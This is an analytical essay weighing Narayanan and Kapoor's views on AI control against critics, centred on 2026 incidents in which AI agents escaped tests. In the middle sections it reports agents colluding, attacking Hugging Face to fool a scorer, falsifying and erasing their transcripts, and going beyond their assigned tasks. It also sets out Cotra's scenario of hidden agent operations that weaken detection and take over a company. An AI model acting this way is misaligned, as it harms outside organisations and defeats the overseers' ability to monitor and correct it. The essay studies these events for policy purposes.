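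That is a reasonable plan, but calling deception an engineering problem leaves open how hard it is to solve. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the advantage of looking inside a system depends on its design and on how much developers invest in understanding it. The story about the robot doesn't help either, because it shows why people would catch a stupid machine, and people who worry about deception are worried about intelligent ones.

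### What self-improvement would change

Alexander disagrees mainly about AI that improves AI. He expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer apply. He adds that progress could be very fast even if it is continuous, with no sudden jumps.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this much less, because they think a better technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and using powerful AI. For example, a drug trial still takes time no matter how clever the system that designed the drug is. But they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

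Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to measure how close AI is to doing open-ended AI research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), the agents had some impressive ideas but gave up on the most ambitious ones within a day, often on the basis of poor data. They left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The study used only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the agents' versions. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that their known views could have influenced the study, and they recruited some colleagues who disagreed with them.

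Even if agents overcome these weaknesses, Narayanan and Kapoor think other bottlenecks may slow research down, such as limited computing power or the need for real-world experiments. They cite Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster and the other half doesn't speed up, research goes only about twice as fast. But if AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go 10 times as fast, and at 99% it would go 100 times as fast. The law is therefore reassuring only if a good part of the work can't be automated. The two rejected papers are evidence that some of it can't be, at least with the agents of mid-2026.

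Self-improvement also weakens the parts of their argument that rely on customers, regulators and trials on minor tasks, because these checks apply when a company releases a product. Automated research happens inside the company before any release, and Alexander notes that AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. A year later they admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

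### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should invest in resilience and reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can get powerful AI. These policies include licenses for building it, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience includes protecting the free press, hardening computer systems, requiring companies to report incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They hope that people who disagree about whether superintelligence is coming can accept most of these resilience measures, which would help either way.

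Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce, because knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think it would concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone depend on the same few models. One flaw could then affect all users, as when worms spread through computers running Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepts their economic forecasts but thinks the dangers of AI may justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, while AI requires nothing similarly scarce, and rivals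 can match the best models within months. They argue that a government that tried to keep capable AI from people who would misuse it would need ever more power over what people may publish and build. To prevent biological attacks, they favor screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also works against attackers who don't use AI.

Critics think this position is dangerous because failing to prepare for a real risk would be worse than preparing for one that turns out not to exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, and contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. Alexander doesn't think the distinction holds, since forecasters also disagree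 about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. He compares their reasoning to that of people who didn't prepare for a pandemic in early 2020 because nobody had yet proved that the virus would spread worldwide.

He also doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to surprises. A government can cut off a terrorist group's money more easily when there are a few large banks than when there are thousands of cryptocurrencies. And he says hardly anyone in AI safety wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. Rules for those companies, or a treaty between the United States and China, could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment.

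Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to promote such models cautiously and be ready to change course. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide money. There is therefore a real chance that the US will end up with neither resilience nor restrictions.

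It may also be impossible to change course once a model has been released, because a government can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can, however, repeal a license requirement, just as courts and presidents eventually relaxed the American controls on encryption software that Narayanan and Kapoor include in their own history of restrictions.

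## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about control

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that people can keep a capable system from gaining power even if its aims are bad. In September, they checked this argument against the incidents in an essay of over 13,000 words, which they offered as a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and people who work on AI safety.

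### What the agents did

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each, an agent has to break into a piece of software in a specified way and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on those looked for ways to cheat and found a way to contact one another.

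Two investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

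Within hours of making contact, most of these agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any exercise, so they weren't looking for answers. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for getting the proof improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it.

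Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four smaller incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude they were a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued, but it found no attempt at concealment.

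In a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did at the time.

### Whether security or alignment failed

Kapoor and Narayanan call these incidents "primarily a security story" and write that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Their view is closer to that of many security practitioners, who think companies skipped basic precautions. Many people in AI safety instead see a crisis of alignment, which they expect to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly.

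METR couldn't check that last claim, because its agreement with OpenAI left out the effectiveness of safeguards. The claim is plausible, since agents with no route to the internet could not have attacked anyone outside OpenAI. But the agents' behavior also needs explaining. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

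The practical disagreement is about where extra money would do the most good. The scale of the OpenAI incident supports Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for control. If better training left only one agent in 10,000 willing to start such a scheme, a run of 30,000 agents would still contain about three of them, and each could recruit others. But large numbers also make control harder. A barrier has to withstand the best idea that any of the 30,000 agents comes up with, and if the agents share their discoveries, only one of them has to find a way past it.

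Kapoor and Narayanan also object that the safety community assumes rogue agents might do an endless list of things, and so treats them as catastrophic in themselves. They would rather identify particular risks and build defenses against each. They now consider hacking an urgent risk, since agents can carry it out by themselves, and they think agents may soon change the balance between attackers and defenders. They want similar work on biological and military risks.

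This approach helps governments decide what to fund first, but it depends on identifying the right risks in time. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they didn't expect this one so soon. They say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking because they underplayed how "jagged" its progress is, meaning that it can advance quickly in one field while lagging in others. Someone worried about rogue agents in general can reply that the next dangerous field may be equally hard to predict.

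Narayanan and Kapoor aim most of their remedies at AI companies. They want the law to make these companies clearly liable for what their agents do. They also want more research on controlling capable agents, more work on turning existing research into tools for engineers, and changes inside companies to ensure that engineers use those tools. They are more sympathetic to slowing frontier AI development than their reputation suggests, and argue that standards for how AI companies are run would be a good way to do it.

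In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor said that keeping control of AI would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They are still "cautiously optimistic", but they now say that control will keep up with AI's capabilities only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

### Three claims from 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot story relied on the idea that unreliable systems fail early, while they are still doing unimportant work. The incidents support this in one respect, because they happened during tests, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so OpenAI learned how it behaved before selling it.

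However, the tests themselves did the damage. Developers commonly remove a model's safeguards for hacking tests to see what it can do, so a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use. The scores might not have exposed the problem either, because they would have shown only that the agents were good at hacking. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never ran the check that the agents tried so hard to fool, and the agents could have passed by submitting the proofs they had worked out in the first few hours. They were discovered largely because of their efforts to fool the check.

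Another assumption in the robot story was that bad behavior leads quickly to shutdown and redesign. OpenAI eventually acted firmly. It said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model, and even its own researchers couldn't use it. That is strong evidence that OpenAI could still switch the model off.

It was not quick, though. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems on June 26. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #185* describes an earlier incident, involving a wiki, that OpenAI decided not to disclose. The robot in the story steals from a shop, where somebody is likely to notice, whereas OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, but they kept compromising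 OpenAI's systems. Many of the agents had already stopped on July 12, and METR doesn't know why.

Anthropic was also slow to find one of its cases, which dates from January 2026. It missed the case when it searched about 141,000 transcripts in July, and found it in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI didn't withdraw every model involved in the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack, and METR's investigators used it to help them read the transcripts.

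This last detail matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that AI can help supervise AI. When one agent submitted malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, the AI system analyzing its transcript failed to say clearly that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first may have overstated the problem. METR found no evidence that either was covering up. But a lenient supervisor is a problem even if it is honest, and there was too much material for three people to read themselves.

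The claim that poorly controlled AI makes no business sense has some support. OpenAI has had to rebuild parts of its testing, answer to investigators and defend itself in court. It would presumably lose a lot of business if an agent behaved like this while working for a paying customer.

But the consequences came afterward, and much of the harm fell on others. OpenAI said that the July incident didn't affect its customer data or products, so its customers had little reason to leave. Hugging Face found that the agents had got into five of its customers' datasets. Narayanan and Kapoor had described the same problem among steamboat companies and meatpackers. Of the three claims, the incidents support this one least, and Narayanan and Kapoor have effectively withdrawn it for basic precautions in testing.

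### Whether the next incident will be as visible

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives the most alarming reading. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) recalls the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. Compared with that, Cotra writes, the July attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

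Cotra argues that after another jump of this size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running on the AI company's own computers. She thinks they will probably be capable of this by about the end of February 2027. The operation could then recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company would be handing over more of its work to AI, until the operation in effect controlled the company and the design of future models. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models too.

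Cotra was surprised by how much the agents helped one another. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, because the results would be useful to the rest. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with a lot of pressure.

People who consider the incident an ordinary accident point to the test. ExploitGym's exercises are about hacking, and METR estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that impossible tasks are a well-known way to make AI cheat, and wanted the benchmark retired. Sinha (2026) argues more generally in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that talk of rogue artificial minds misdirects public concern and derails regulation.

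The flawed test explains a lot about why the agents started to cheat, but less about why they made sacrifices for one another or why so few refused to attack a real company. At least one did refuse, reasoning that the attack was malicious. Companies will also keep giving agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's lesson is almost the opposite of Cotra's. They hold that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for people to notice and respond, and they think the incidents support this. The agents' behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". The public also reacted fiercely, and the two give the safety community some credit for that.

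Whether the agents were bad at hiding or weren't trying to hide matters a lot here, and the evidence is mixed. Greenblatt (2026), the investigation team's member from Redwood Research, writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Cotra thinks they could easily have been much stealthier if they had been worried about people instead of the scorer.

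But the agents also had to tamper with records to fool the scorer, so their efforts are some evidence of how well they could hide their actions. They falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. The falsifications METR found were obvious tests, though better ones would have been harder to find. The agents also tried hard to erase earlier entries from their records, but METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by July 13. So Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that these agents couldn't have hidden everything. This is only limited reassurance, because OpenAI took days to notice agents that were hardly hiding from people.

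Cotra's "50%" is an impression rather than a calculation, and the later steps all require a company to keep handing work to systems it has failed to check. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that people could refuse at any of those steps, but after July they can't assume that AI companies will refuse unprompted.

### What courts and auditors can do

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes an argument much like Narayanan and Kapoor's. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that puts growth before safety.

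But the state also says in the same complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state is right, OpenAI's choices caused the incidents, and it is also true that nobody was directing or correcting the agents for days at a time. People then regained control, so these were temporary losses of control that began with an institution's decisions.

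OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). The company also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Its reply is partly true, as Anthropic's cases show, but a problem that all the leading companies share is a better argument for regulation than against it.

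The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the free AI use that METR's investigators needed to analyze a single incident. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

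The federal response relies on agreement with AI companies. On December 3, the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders set a December 31 deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The six companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These measures are close to the organizational standards that Kapoor and Narayanan asked for in September. But the underlying accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

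All of this has happened faster than the response to social media. Within five months of the attack, OpenAI was facing a state lawsuit and its main rivals had agreed to audits. One reason is that the harm was easy to trace, because Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and could find out who. That is rarely possible with harm from a social media feed. The response is therefore good evidence that institutions can react to a visible incident, but weaker evidence about the slow form of loss of control, which may have no incident to investigate.

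METR's own inquiry suggests how the audits could go wrong. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on seven questions, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and that the report mentions every important redaction. It also admits that, while drafting, it kept in mind that a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. Auditors whom the companies hire will have similar reasons to be careful.

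In July, before this inquiry began, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One LessWrong commenter went further and suggested a law forcing AI companies to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. California already has subpoena power, and according to its complaint, OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.
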